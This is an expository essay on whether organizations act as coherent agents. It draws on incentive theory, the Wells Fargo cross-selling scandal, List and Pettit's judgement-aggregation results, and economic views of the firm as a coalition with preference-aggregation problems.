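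Suppose ten lawyers share their firm's income equally and nobody can tell who contributed what. A lawyer who brings in another $1,000 keeps $100 of it. If effort is as burdensome for them as it was for the salesperson, each lawyer works a tenth as hard as would be best for all ten. Changing the shares doesn't solve this, because raising one lawyer's share means lowering another's. For all ten to make the ideal effort, each would have to receive the whole of any extra dollar they brought in. Since the firm can't tell who brought it in, it would have to pay all ten lawyers a dollar for each extra dollar it earned.

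In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) concludes that someone has to be able to pay the team less than it produces. An outside owner could promise each lawyer a full share if the firm's income reaches the ideal total, and keep everything if it doesn't. Any lawyer who slacks then loses the whole share, so each has a reason to work if the others do. The partners could instead agree to destroy the money after a bad year, but when a bad year came they would rather divide it. Holmström suggests that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers therefore have an advantage over partnerships.

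The scheme is harsh, since one person's slip costs everyone a year's income. It also gives the outside owner an interest in seeing the team narrowly miss its target. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that the scheme doesn't generally work when the members dislike risk. Rasmusen finds that such teams can manage without an outsider by using a "massacre" contract, under which all members but one lose out when output is too low, and the money stays in the team. Many lawyers seem unlikely to sign such a contract.

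### One number for thousands of people

An owner with thirty branches can't write a carefully designed contract for every cashier, but can ask each branch for its profit. That requires trustworthy bookkeeping. In double entry, the bookkeeper records every transaction in two places. When a shop buys $5,000 of stock on credit, its stock and its debts both rise by $5,000. When it sells the stock for $8,000 in cash, its cash and sales each rise by $8,000, and $5,000 moves from stock to costs, leaving a profit of $3,000. The two sides must always balance, so checking the totals exposes an entry missing from one side, but not a fake sale entered properly on both.

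If each branch has its own books, headquarters can see which branches make money and which lose it. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises based an argument about delegation on this in his 1944 book *Bureaucracy*. In *Management Under the Profit System*, he argues that customers' demands affect every department of even a very large firm, because they show up in each department's profit and loss. The owner therefore needs to give a branch manager only one instruction: to make as much profit as possible. The manager can decide everything else, and the accounts will show the results.

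Mises later described in *Human Action* how this can be repeated at every level. The owner appoints assistants, who appoint assistants with smaller duties, until there is a hierarchy of managers, each a sort of junior partner of the owner. Weber's officials are consistent because they follow rules, whereas Mises's managers may do completely different things, and the firm is still consistent in the sense that they are all trying to raise the same figure. Mises thought a police force could not work like this, since nobody buys its services at a market price, and that public offices therefore need detailed rules.

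Holmström is much more doubtful, partly from experience. Before becoming an economist, he worked for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, on a huge mathematical model that would tell top management where to invest. The model needed data from the factories, whose managers wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. Holmström gave up on the model and proposed that factories pay a market-like price for their funds, but that failed too. In his Nobel lecture, he calls attempts to bring the market inside the firm generally misguided.

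Which side is right depends on how much of what the owner cares about is reflected in the profit figure. For a branch that sells bread for cash, nearly all of it is, so Mises's single instruction may be enough. But a factory can raise this year's profit by neglecting its machines, and Holmström and Milgrom note that accountants are bad at valuing such assets, which is why accountants mostly record their original cost.

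Profit alone also flatters large divisions. A division that earns $2 million on $10 million of assets does better than one that earns $3 million on $60 million. In the 1910s, Donaldson Brown of the chemical company DuPont worked out a way to compare them, now called the DuPont formula:

return on investment = margin × turnover = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ assets)

If the first division has sales of $20 million, its margin is 10 percent and its turnover is 2, so its return is 20 percent. A grocery chain with a margin of 2 percent gets the same return if its turnover is 10. The formula also helps headquarters find out what went wrong. If the first division's return drops to 16 percent, its margin may have fallen to 8 percent, perhaps because costs rose. Or its turnover may have fallen to 1.6, perhaps because unsold goods are piling up. Both may also have fallen, each by a smaller amount. Brown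 moved to General Motors in 1921, when DuPont owned a large part of it. There the formula let a small group of top managers compare car divisions that made their own decisions about design and sales.

### The good project that a good division rejects

When a manager's career depends on return on investment, the measure can lead the manager to reject projects that would benefit the firm. Suppose the division that earns $2 million on $10 million can invest another $2 million in a project that will earn $0.3 million a year, a return of 15 percent. The firm's capital costs 10 percent, so the firm would gain $0.1 million a year after that cost. But the division would then earn $2.3 million on $12 million, and its return would fall from 20 to 19.2 percent. A manager whom headquarters judges on that return will reject the project.

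A weak division makes the opposite mistake. If it earns only $0.5 million on $10 million, a project that returns 8 percent will raise its average return, even though the capital costs more than 8 percent.

Headquarters can fix both mistakes by judging each division on its profit after a charge for the capital it uses.

| Division and project | Return before | Return after | Profit after 10% charge, before | Profit after 10% charge, after |
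|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong division, $2m project earning $0.30m | 20% | 19.2% | $1.00m | $1.10m |
| Weak division, $2m project earning $0.16m | 5% | 5.5% | −$0.50m | −$0.54m |

On the first measure, the firm puts $2 million into a project that earns $0.16 million while refusing one that earns $0.30 million. Each manager is consistently raising the number that headquarters asked for, but the firm is incoherent because each division compares a new project with its own past average. New capital has to earn more than 20 percent in the strong division but only more than 5 percent in the weak one. The second measure applies the same capital charge to both divisions, so the strong one accepts its project and the weak one rejects its own.

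Charging divisions for capital doesn't remove every bad incentive. Accountants write down the value of machines as they age. If the strong division's assets fall from $10 million to $5 million on paper while it still earns $2 million, its return doubles to 40 percent, and its profit after the charge rises from $1.0 million to $1.5 million. The division is performing no better, but its manager now has a reason to put off buying new machines, especially if a promotion is due before the old ones break down.

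### Wells Fargo's accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo shows how strongly a numerical target can influence a large organization's behavior. The main official account is the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2020, in which prosecutors held off charges on certain conditions and the bank admitted the facts set out in a long statement.

The bank's largest unit, the Community Bank, ran its branches and brought in more than half of its revenue. Its strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000, the bank published the average number of products per household and told investors that the figure's steady rise proved the strategy was working. It also said it sold people only what they needed.

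Managers at the Community Bank raised sales targets nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people there thought the targets were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees met them instead by forging signatures to open accounts, inventing PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had ordered, and moving customers' money into new accounts so that these would count as sales. Between 2002 and 2016, the bank created millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products. When managers set each year's targets, they rarely allowed for false sales in the previous year's figures, so cheating in one year increased the pressure to cheat in the next.

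Senior people knew early on. In 2004 an internal investigations manager wrote of a "growing plague". Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed over 5,300 employees for breaching sales ethics, nearly all of them from the branches.

In 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion. According to the federal deposit insurer's inspector general (FDIC OIG), the $3 billion settled one criminal and two civil matters and included $500 million for investors. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had capped the bank's size. It lifted the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Individuals paid far less. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that another bank regulator had collected a little over $43 million in penalties in its cases against eleven former executives.

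### Incoherent, or coherent about the wrong number

One can describe Wells Fargo as a firm at odds with itself, since one part of the bank set targets that employees could hardly meet honestly and another part fired them for cheating. Holmström cites an estimate that the false accounts brought in only $2.6 million. The bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the 2016 settlements. A single agent that wanted long-run profit would not have chosen to lose so much value for so little revenue.

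Wells Fargo's independent directors lean towards this explanation. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blames a decentralized structure in which heads of units were told to "run it like you own it" and the risk, legal and audit departments deferred to them. The directors write that they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only through the 2016 settlements. They were investigating their own bank, and it is convenient for them to blame a unit that kept things from them. But the Department of Justice also found that the unit's leaders had played down the problem to the board.

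The other answer is that the Community Bank steadily pursued one goal, a higher cross-sell figure. Its leader kept the sales model when regional executives objected that it produced worthless accounts. In 2012 a senior colleague suggested ending rewards for accounts that were never funded, but the model stayed. In 2013 the unit began counting another product in the figure without telling investors, and that product accounted for more than a third of the figure's growth that year. The unit also developed a more accurate measure, which counted only products in use, but kept it private, partly because investors might have asked about past sales. The head of deposit products explained one unattainable plan by writing that the unit's leader was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

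An observer would have predicted most of these decisions correctly by assuming that the Community Bank wanted the figure to rise, and most of them wrongly by assuming that it wanted to meet its customers' needs. However, the unit tightened its controls from about 2013, which slowed the figure's growth, so it was also pursuing other goals to some extent.

The Community Bank was fairly coherent, but the company that contained it was not, because the company's investigators, board and largest unit worked towards different things. The directors' data support the idea that the targets drove behaviour. As the targets rose, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. It was above 95 percent by 2016, after the growth in targets had slowed, though tighter controls must have helped too.

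Headquarters seems to have tracked the wrong measure, as a defender of Mises could argue. Accounts that earned almost nothing would have done little for a unit judged on profit. But bonuses were only part of the problem. Wells Fargo's directors found that employees who cheated blamed pressure from their managers more often than they blamed their pay, as one would expect from Holmström's point about careers. Some managers called their staff several times a day to ask about sales.

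Wells Fargo abolished its sales targets for branches and in January 2017 introduced bonuses for customer service. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning implies that such bonuses should be small, because good service is hard to measure. Some employees had already evaded measurement by changing the phone numbers on customers' accounts so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would never reach those customers.

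## The view that a well-designed group is an agent in its own right

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organized group is an agent in its own right, a position that philosophers call group-agent realism. Their reasons are that such a group can form judgements that most of its members reject, and that nobody can make good sense of it by looking at its members one by one. Saying that Wells Fargo's largest unit wanted its sales figure to rise may be only shorthand for what its managers wanted, but List and Pettit think that for some groups such statements are more than shorthand.

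Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes this view before arguing against it. It holds that a group is nothing more than its members and how they are organized. It also holds that something is a mind because of what its parts do, not what they are made of, so a show of hands can play the same role in a committee as a brain event plays in a person. Group agency also differs from ordinary cooperation. Two people who carry a sofa upstairs share an intention, but that intention exists only in their heads.

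List and Pettit set three requirements for a group agent. Somebody must be able to act on its judgements, the judgements must be coherent, and they must be true as far as the available evidence allows. Most of the argument concerns coherence, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

The difficulty first came up in legal scholarship on courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, borrow an example from two scholars in that field, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (Q).

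| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | "P and Q": liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because two judges accept the contract and two accept the breach, but only one accepts both, as liability requires. People usually hope that an organization will be more coherent than its members, but here it is less coherent.

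Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions. Voting on each question separately can even produce a verdict that nobody supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority of two to one accepts each condition.

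Such cases need not be rare. Suppose the judges decide independently and each is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views on P and Q. A court of three judges will then contradict itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. As the group grows, the share approaches 25 percent. Real judges have read the same evidence and will often agree, which makes a contradiction less likely.

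The questions can also come up at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on that decision, whether or not a majority still likes what those votes imply.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgements into a set of group judgements, and require it to meet three conditions.

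- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member is rational.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which view, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a question depends only on the members' judgements on that question, and in the same way for every question.

They also want the group's judgements to be rational, meaning complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The theorem states that no procedure can meet all of these conditions when two or more people judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

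The proof for three members uses the judges in the table. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has refused the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has also refused.

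If one member of a two-person group accepts "P and Q" and the other denies it, the proposition and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The proof covers larger groups by adding members whose views balance out. It therefore applies to simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and unanimity. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, although Arrow's concerns rankings of options rather than judgements about linked propositions.

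### What each way out costs

Courts and committees reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of these requirements. The table shows what the main ways of doing so would mean for the three judges.

| How the court decides | What it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It votes on contract and breach and derives the verdict | Systematicity | Liable |
| It votes in a fixed order, and earlier results bind later ones | Systematicity | Depends on the order |
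| It takes a straw vote, discusses any conflict and votes again | Systematicity | Depends on who changes a vote |
| The presiding judge decides everything | Anonymity | That judge's view |
| It counts on the judges' views lining up | Universal domain | Fails in this case |
| It accepts only what more than two-thirds support | Completeness | No judgement on any question |

The first method, the premise-based procedure, derives liability from the majority's votes on contract and breach, and ignores how a majority would have voted on liability itself. Whether this makes the court more accurate depends on the facts of the case. Suppose each judge is right about each question 80 percent of the time, independently. If the defendant is liable, the premise-based court finds this 80 percent of the time, and a court that votes only on liability finds it 70 percent of the time. But if there was a contract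 and no breach, the premise-based court wrongly finds the defendant liable in 9 percent of cases, and the other court in 7 percent.

A priority order is more general, because the group needn't agree on which propositions are reasons. But whoever sets the order may be able to choose the outcome. If the judges vote on the contract and then on the breach, they must find the defendant liable. If they vote on the contract and then on liability, they accept the contract and clear the defendant, so they must hold that there was no breach. If they vote on the breach and then on liability, they must hold that the contract was invalid. Each result is consistent, but each overrules the majority on a different proposition. List and Pettit admit that people will often disagree about which propositions should come first.

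Pettit favours the straw vote, in which the judges would see that their majority views conflict, discuss which one to give up, and vote again. This is more flexible than a fixed rule and keeps everyone involved, but the second vote may still be inconsistent.

Members line up if they could stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and that person's answers are consistent. The three judges can't form such a row. List and Pettit doubt that discussion would reliably produce one, even on a panel of experts.

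If a group votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted proposition. At least one member must therefore accept all of them, so they can't contradict each other. With three propositions, each needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members, so three judges would have to be unanimous. A group with this rule would often be unable to decide anything.

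### Made, not born

List and Pettit base their conclusion about agency on these escapes. A group that has to act needs judgements that are complete enough and consistent. To reach such judgements whatever its members think, it must sometimes adopt one that most of them reject. Two groups whose members hold the same views can also reach different judgements because they use different procedures. Someone who knew how every member would answer each question couldn't predict the group's answers by taking the majority view on each one.

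Pettit writes that group agents are "made, not born". Three judges who happen to share a train compartment become an agent only by adopting a procedure for finding and removing conflicts among their joint judgements, and by continuing to follow it. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* goes further, claiming that groups that hold themselves to reason in this way are persons of an institutional kind as well as subjects with intentions.

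The philosopher Leo Townsend contrasts this with the older idea, which Pettit traces to Hegel's influence, that some higher force animates a group and gives it a single centre. Pettit rejects that idea as mysterious. But Townsend doubts that Pettit can avoid mystery and still have the group explain anything that its members don't, and asks who makes the group. If the members make it, their aims seem to explain it, but if the group makes itself, it would have to exist before it was made. Pettit could answer that a group's founders, like the builders of some machines, can't foresee how their creation will behave. This answer is plausible for a court that applies its rule mechanically, but less so for one that settles each conflict by discussion, because its members remake the group each time.

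### Members who vote to get their way

Everything so far assumes that members vote honestly. Moen argues that they often won't, and that treating the group as an agent hides this.

Moen's example is a committee that will give a junior academic tenure only if the candidate is a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, the second thinks only the research is good, and the third thinks only the teaching is. If all three vote honestly and the committee uses the premise-based procedure, the candidate gets tenure, even though the second and third members think the candidate shouldn't. If those two care about the outcome, the second will vote against the research and the third against the teaching. The committee will then reject the candidate on both counts, and its reasons will be consistent.

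If the committee votes directly on tenure, the same two members can honestly vote no, and the candidate fails again. Now suppose they care most about getting the committee to endorse the merits they see in the candidate. They will vote honestly on research and teaching under the premise-based procedure, and in a direct vote they will vote for tenure despite their doubts, so the candidate gets tenure either way. In Moen's cases, the result therefore depends on what the members care about and not on the procedure, which was supposed to give the group a mind of its own.

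Tactical voting can also make a group assert something that none of its members believes. Moen describes a party whose three members all accept that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, one because it would harm the economy and the other because it would restrict liberty. Since the party derives its policy from its stated beliefs, both vote against every premise for cutting emissions, and the party denies that emissions cause warming. An observer could predict this denial from what the two members want, but would get it wrong by assuming that the party believes what the evidence shows.

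List and Franz Dietrich proved in 2007 that members can manipulate a reasonably responsive procedure that always gives complete and consistent judgements on linked questions, unless one member dictates the result. *Group Agency* suggests changing what members care about, or building a culture in which they approve of honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want approval and would disapprove of a lie. They are unlikely to disapprove when the lie gives most of them the decision they wanted.

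This is a serious objection to the claim that the procedure puts the group in charge, but it is less damaging to the idea that groups can be coherent, and Moen accepts that the tactical votes leave the committee's judgements consistent. The examples also assume that members can predict the others' votes and lie without consequences. A judge who denies that a contract was valid usually has to defend this in writing to colleagues who have read the contract. And the party's denial may be easier to predict than Moen suggests, because people also persuade themselves to disbelieve facts that would commit them to policies they dislike. Moen would answer that a person who does so isn't made up of several agents misleading one another.

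### Explaining the group by its members after all

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) attack a different step in List and Pettit's argument. On their reconstruction, the argument needs the premise that a group is reducible to its members only if systematicity holds. The court violates systematicity when it derives liability from the votes on contract and breach. But anyone who knows the rule and those votes can work out the verdict. The failure of systematicity implies only that the votes on liability alone don't determine the verdict.

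Alexander and Morley also question whether the conditions describe what real groups do or what they ought to do. They examined how a powerful international regulatory board makes its judgements and found that each condition can fail in ways that are easy to explain in terms of individuals. They accept that an irreducible group agent is conceivable, but they see little evidence that one exists and think the burden of proof is now on those who defend the idea.

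Much of the disagreement is about the word "irreducible". *Group Agency* states that we have "little chance of tracking the dispositions of the group agent" by studying individuals, and calls the group's autonomy epistemological, meaning that it concerns what we can know. Alexander and Morley reply that this is true but uninteresting if it only means that tracking the members would take too much time. But by Daniel Dennett's standard, that difficulty is often reason enough to treat something as an agent, as with the chess computer. List and Pettit can therefore keep a modest version of their claim, but it has to be tested group by group, since following the members is easy for a court of three and may be hopeless for a large ministry.

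The economist Robert Sugden's review of *Group Agency*, *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), questions whether a group's judgements must be consistent. List and Pettit argue that they must, because contradictory judgements can't guide action. This is convincing for a court, which must either order the defendant to pay or not, but less so for a parliament that votes to balance the budget, cut taxes and protect all spending, and then borrows the difference. The parliament's judgements conflict, but civil servants still get paid and trains still run. Some liberals have argued that inconsistency in a democratic body need not be bad, though List and Pettit remain unpersuaded.

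The political philosopher Gerald Gaus made the related objection that orderly groups can arise without any collective reasoning. People who cross a field by the shortest route wear a path that others follow for decades, without anyone having to vote on where it goes. Regular behaviour by a group is therefore weak evidence that it is an agent. An observer would need to see the group correct a conflict among its judgements, or change course for a reason, as a court does when it notices that its rulings are inconsistent.

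### From three judges to 100,000 employees

The theory works best for courts, boards and committees, where a few people vote on connected questions and must give reasons. It explains why the order of business matters to these groups, why they treat earlier decisions as binding, and how an honest committee can announce a view that none of its members holds. It also gives a reason other than speed for a chair's casting authority. List and Pettit note that company directors implicitly have the job of keeping the company's judgements consistent, subject to shareholder revolt.

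Large firms are harder to fit. In a firm of 100,000 people, most employees never vote on anything, and the chief executive's opinion counts for more than a cashier's, so anonymity fails. List and Pettit can allow for this by letting different people judge different premises. An aircraft maker might have its engineers decide whether a wing is strong enough, its lawyers whether regulators will approve it and its accountants whether it will be profitable, and build the wing only if all three say yes. This premise-based procedure with a division of labour would make the final decision consistent with the departments' judgements, but not necessarily correct. If a project depends on 20 such judgements and each is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time.

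A consistent rule for combining judgements also does not explain why the engineers would report honestly, or how much of their report would reach the top. Those depend on pay, careers and the number of handovers. Conflicts are also harder to find when there are many judgements. The court had only three majority views, so the judges could see on one sheet of paper that the three were inconsistent together, although any two were compatible. A firm with 1,000 recorded judgements would have to check about 166 million sets of three to find every conflict of that kind. Wells Fargo left even a simpler conflict, between its investigators' warnings and its claims to investors, uncorrected for years.

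## The view that a firm is a coalition and has no preferences of its own

Many economists would not be surprised that Wells Fargo left such a conflict unresolved, because they regard a firm as a coalition of people who want different things rather than as one agent. On this view, the firm's apparent goal is the bargain its members have struck for now.

### A firm as a bundle of contracts

The best-known statement of this view is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They call most organizations "legal fictions", meaning that the law treats them as individuals although they are not. In their account, a firm is the common party to many contracts with workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, all of whom have their own aims. The contracts bring these aims into balance, much as trading does in a market. Jensen and Meckling think that asking what a firm's objective should be, or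 whether it has a social responsibility, is as misleading as saying that the wheat market intends a rise in the price of wheat. They extend the point to universities, cities and the American federal government.

On this view, people pursue goals, but a firm full of people who each do the best they can for themselves need not do the best it can for anyone. For example, a founder who owns an entire company could spend $1,000 of its money on an office painting that is worth only $600 to the founder. The founder would bear the whole cost, so doesn't buy it. After selling 60 percent of the shares, the founder would bear only $400 of the cost, so buys it.

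Investors who expect the founder to buy paintings with the firm's money will pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to invite auditors in. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the investors spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss from the bad decisions that remain. Some loss remains even under the best contracts, because preventing every such purchase would cost more than the paintings.

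The idea has been very influential among lawyers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* reports over 12,000 citations in legal scholarship and treats the theory as a foundation of the doctrine that companies should put shareholders first. The theory is an odd foundation for that doctrine because it implies that a company cannot put anyone first.

Jensen and Meckling admit that their definition has little content of its own and mainly directs attention to the contracts. It doesn't settle whether a firm is an agent in Dennett's sense, because that depends on what predicts the firm's behaviour and not on its legal status. An aircraft maker, unlike the wheat market, has a budget, a ten-year plan and people whose job is to notice when this year's decisions contradict last year's. But the contract view explains the painting better, because the company's goals alone give no reason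 for it to start buying art after a sale of shares.

### Goals that members bargain over

James March and Richard Cyert reached a similar conclusion in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by thinking about managers rather than contracts. Gibbons quotes their premise in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019): "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

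In Cyert and March's account, members of a firm win one another's support with side payments, many of which are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise helps decide what the school will do, so the dean is doing more than dividing up a fixed sum. Such a promise can make the school look single-minded for years, even if half the faculty never wanted the policy.

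Members often don't settle their conflicts. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe how a firm can deal with conflicting aims by attending to them one after another. A furniture factory, for instance, may face pressure both to keep production smooth and to accept special orders from customers. For some months it makes long runs of the same chair. When complaints pile up, it accepts special orders until costs rise, and then it returns to long runs. No one has to decide how much smooth production to give up for fewer complaints.

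Judged as a single agent, the factory keeps reversing itself. But an observer who knew both targets could predict its behavior quite well from which one it was currently missing. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a study by Henrich Greve that fits this pattern, in which insurers turned their attention to growing once they had met their profit goals.

Conflict also affects how accurate a firm's information is. Cyert and March expected departments to shade their reports to influence decisions, and readers to correct for it. If headquarters habitually cuts sales forecasts by a sixth, a sales manager who expects to sell 100 machines has a reason to forecast 120. A new manager who honestly forecasts 100 will get a budget for 83.

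Gibbons contrasts this with Simon's work. Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less rational. Gibbons thinks the same organization can be both, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organizations. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

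Cohen, March and Olsen go further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They describe "organized anarchies", such as universities, whose preferences are vague and inconsistent, whose members don't understand how the organization works, and whose decision makers come and go. They compare a pending decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand. A meeting about hiring a lecturer may turn into an argument about parking. People may also have a solution before they have a problem, so someone who likes computers will propose one for whatever comes up.

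Cohen and colleagues' computer simulation has ten decision makers, ten decisions and twenty problems. In each period, every participant works on the decision that seems closest to completion, and the problems move between decisions in the same way. Jonaityte and Warglien explain that participants mostly decide before any problem has come up or after the problems have moved elsewhere, so most decisions solve no problems. The theory would describe a payroll office poorly, and Cohen and colleagues say that it describes part of what almost any organization does, but never all of it.

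### Three directors and Arrow's theorem

These accounts describe how firms tend to behave. They leave open whether a better procedure could combine the members' conflicting aims into one consistent set of preferences. Several theorems limit what any such procedure can do.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the oldest difficulty in 1785. Three directors must choose between building a factory, paying a dividend and funding research.

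| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Factory | Dividend | Research |
| Director 2 | Dividend | Research | Factory |
| Director 3 | Research | Factory | Dividend |

A majority of the board prefers the factory to the dividend, the dividend to research, and research to the factory. Each of the three directors has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences run in a circle. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. When each director is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a circle arises in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 percent.

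Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, whatever the members' rankings are. He required the group's ranking to be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how the members rank A and B, not on their opinion of C. Only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that the same member's preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

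A points system shows what can happen without the condition about C. Suppose five directors each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank the factory first, the dividend second and research last. The other two rank the dividend first, research second and the factory last. The dividend wins with seven points, against six for the factory and two for research. But if someone withdraws research, which nobody ranked first, the factory beats the dividend by three votes to two. The board's ranking has no circles, but a member can change the board's choice by adding or removing a proposal that has no chance of winning.

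### Partners who differ in patience

Arrow allowed members to have any rankings. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show that problems arise even when a firm's members all want more money and disagree only about how long to wait for it. Their working paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice*, became a journal article in 2015.

A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 values a dollar next year at 50 cents today, and a dollar in two years at 25 cents. Suppose two business partners have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and make decisions by adding up their utilities. Their firm can pay each of them $10,000 in year five or $13,000 in year six. The table gives the value of each payment in thousands of dollars.

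| | Five years ahead: 10 in year five | Five years ahead: 13 in year six | In year five: 10 now | In year five: 13 next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient partner (0.5) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Patient partner (0.9) | 5.90 | 6.91 | 10 | 11.7 |
| Sum | 6.22 | 7.11 | 20 | 18.2 |

Five years before the first payment, the partnership plans to pass up the payment of 10 and wait for the 13. When the first payment comes due, it takes the 10. Neither partner has changed their mind, since the impatient one always preferred the 10 and the patient one the 13. But the impatient partner hardly cares about anything five years away, so the patient partner's preference decides the early plan. As the date approaches, the impatient partner's stake grows faster than the patient partner's. Two years before the first payment the partnership still plans to wait, but one year before, it plans to take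 the 10.

Jackson and Yariv prove that when members differ in patience, adding their utilities with any positive weights always creates this kind of bias towards the present. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay. The same formula describes a single person who plans to wait for a reward of 100 but then takes an earlier reward of 60, although here every member of the group is consistent.

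Their main theorem covers every other way of combining utilities as well. If members differ at all in patience, any method that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator is time-inconsistent. The proof builds on a result by Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that preferences which are consistent in the required sense must apply a single discount factor to all years. The partners might try the average of theirs, 0.7. In slides for a 2012 talk, Jackson and Yariv explain why averaging fails, and their argument is easy to adapt to the two partners. Suppose a scheme pays each partner $47 now, costs each $140 next year, and pays each $100 the year after:

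- at 0.5, it is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = $2;
- at 0.9, it is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = $2;
- at 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −$2.

Both partners want the scheme, but their firm rejects it. The same can happen with any discount factor the firm uses, except the partners' own factors of 0.5 and 0.9. To be consistent and never reject what both partners want, the firm therefore has to use one of those two, which means that one partner decides.

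Majority voting doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv find that votes on plans for spending over time can run in circles like the directors', so the member with middling patience doesn't always settle them. Impatient members care mostly about the early years and patient ones about the total, while those in between care more about how the money is spread. Someone can therefore nearly always design a plan that two of these blocs prefer to the current one.

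### Letting the date count

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept Jackson and Yariv's mathematics but reject the conclusion that groups must be time-inconsistent. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency tacitly assumes what they call time invariance, which requires a group to rank future plans the same way in whatever year it considers them. If the ranking can depend on the date, a group can combine its members' different degrees of patience and still carry out its plans.

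To do so, it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year and rescale the weights to add up to one. The two partners start with equal weights. By year five, the impatient partner's weight has fallen to 0.5⁵/(0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵), or about 5 percent, and the patient partner's has risen to about 95 percent. The 10 is then worth 10 to the partnership and the 13 is worth 0.05 × 6.5 + 0.95 × 11.7, or about 11.4, so the partnership waits as planned.

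Millner and Heal think this is often better than the alternative, though it may look unfair to the impatient partner. They imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends freely and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who gives the twins equal weight at every date would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, since the past can't be changed and Ada now has less. Most people would feel that Ada has already had her share, and shifting the weights over time takes that into account.

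Millner and Heal find constant weights more realistic when a group's members change. If a nation discovers oil that will last for generations, the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract by weighing their own opinions, and earlier generations have no vote. A partnership with the same members for thirty years resembles the twins. A listed company, whose shareholders and managers keep changing, seems closer to the oil nation, unless a contract or statute binds the newcomers.

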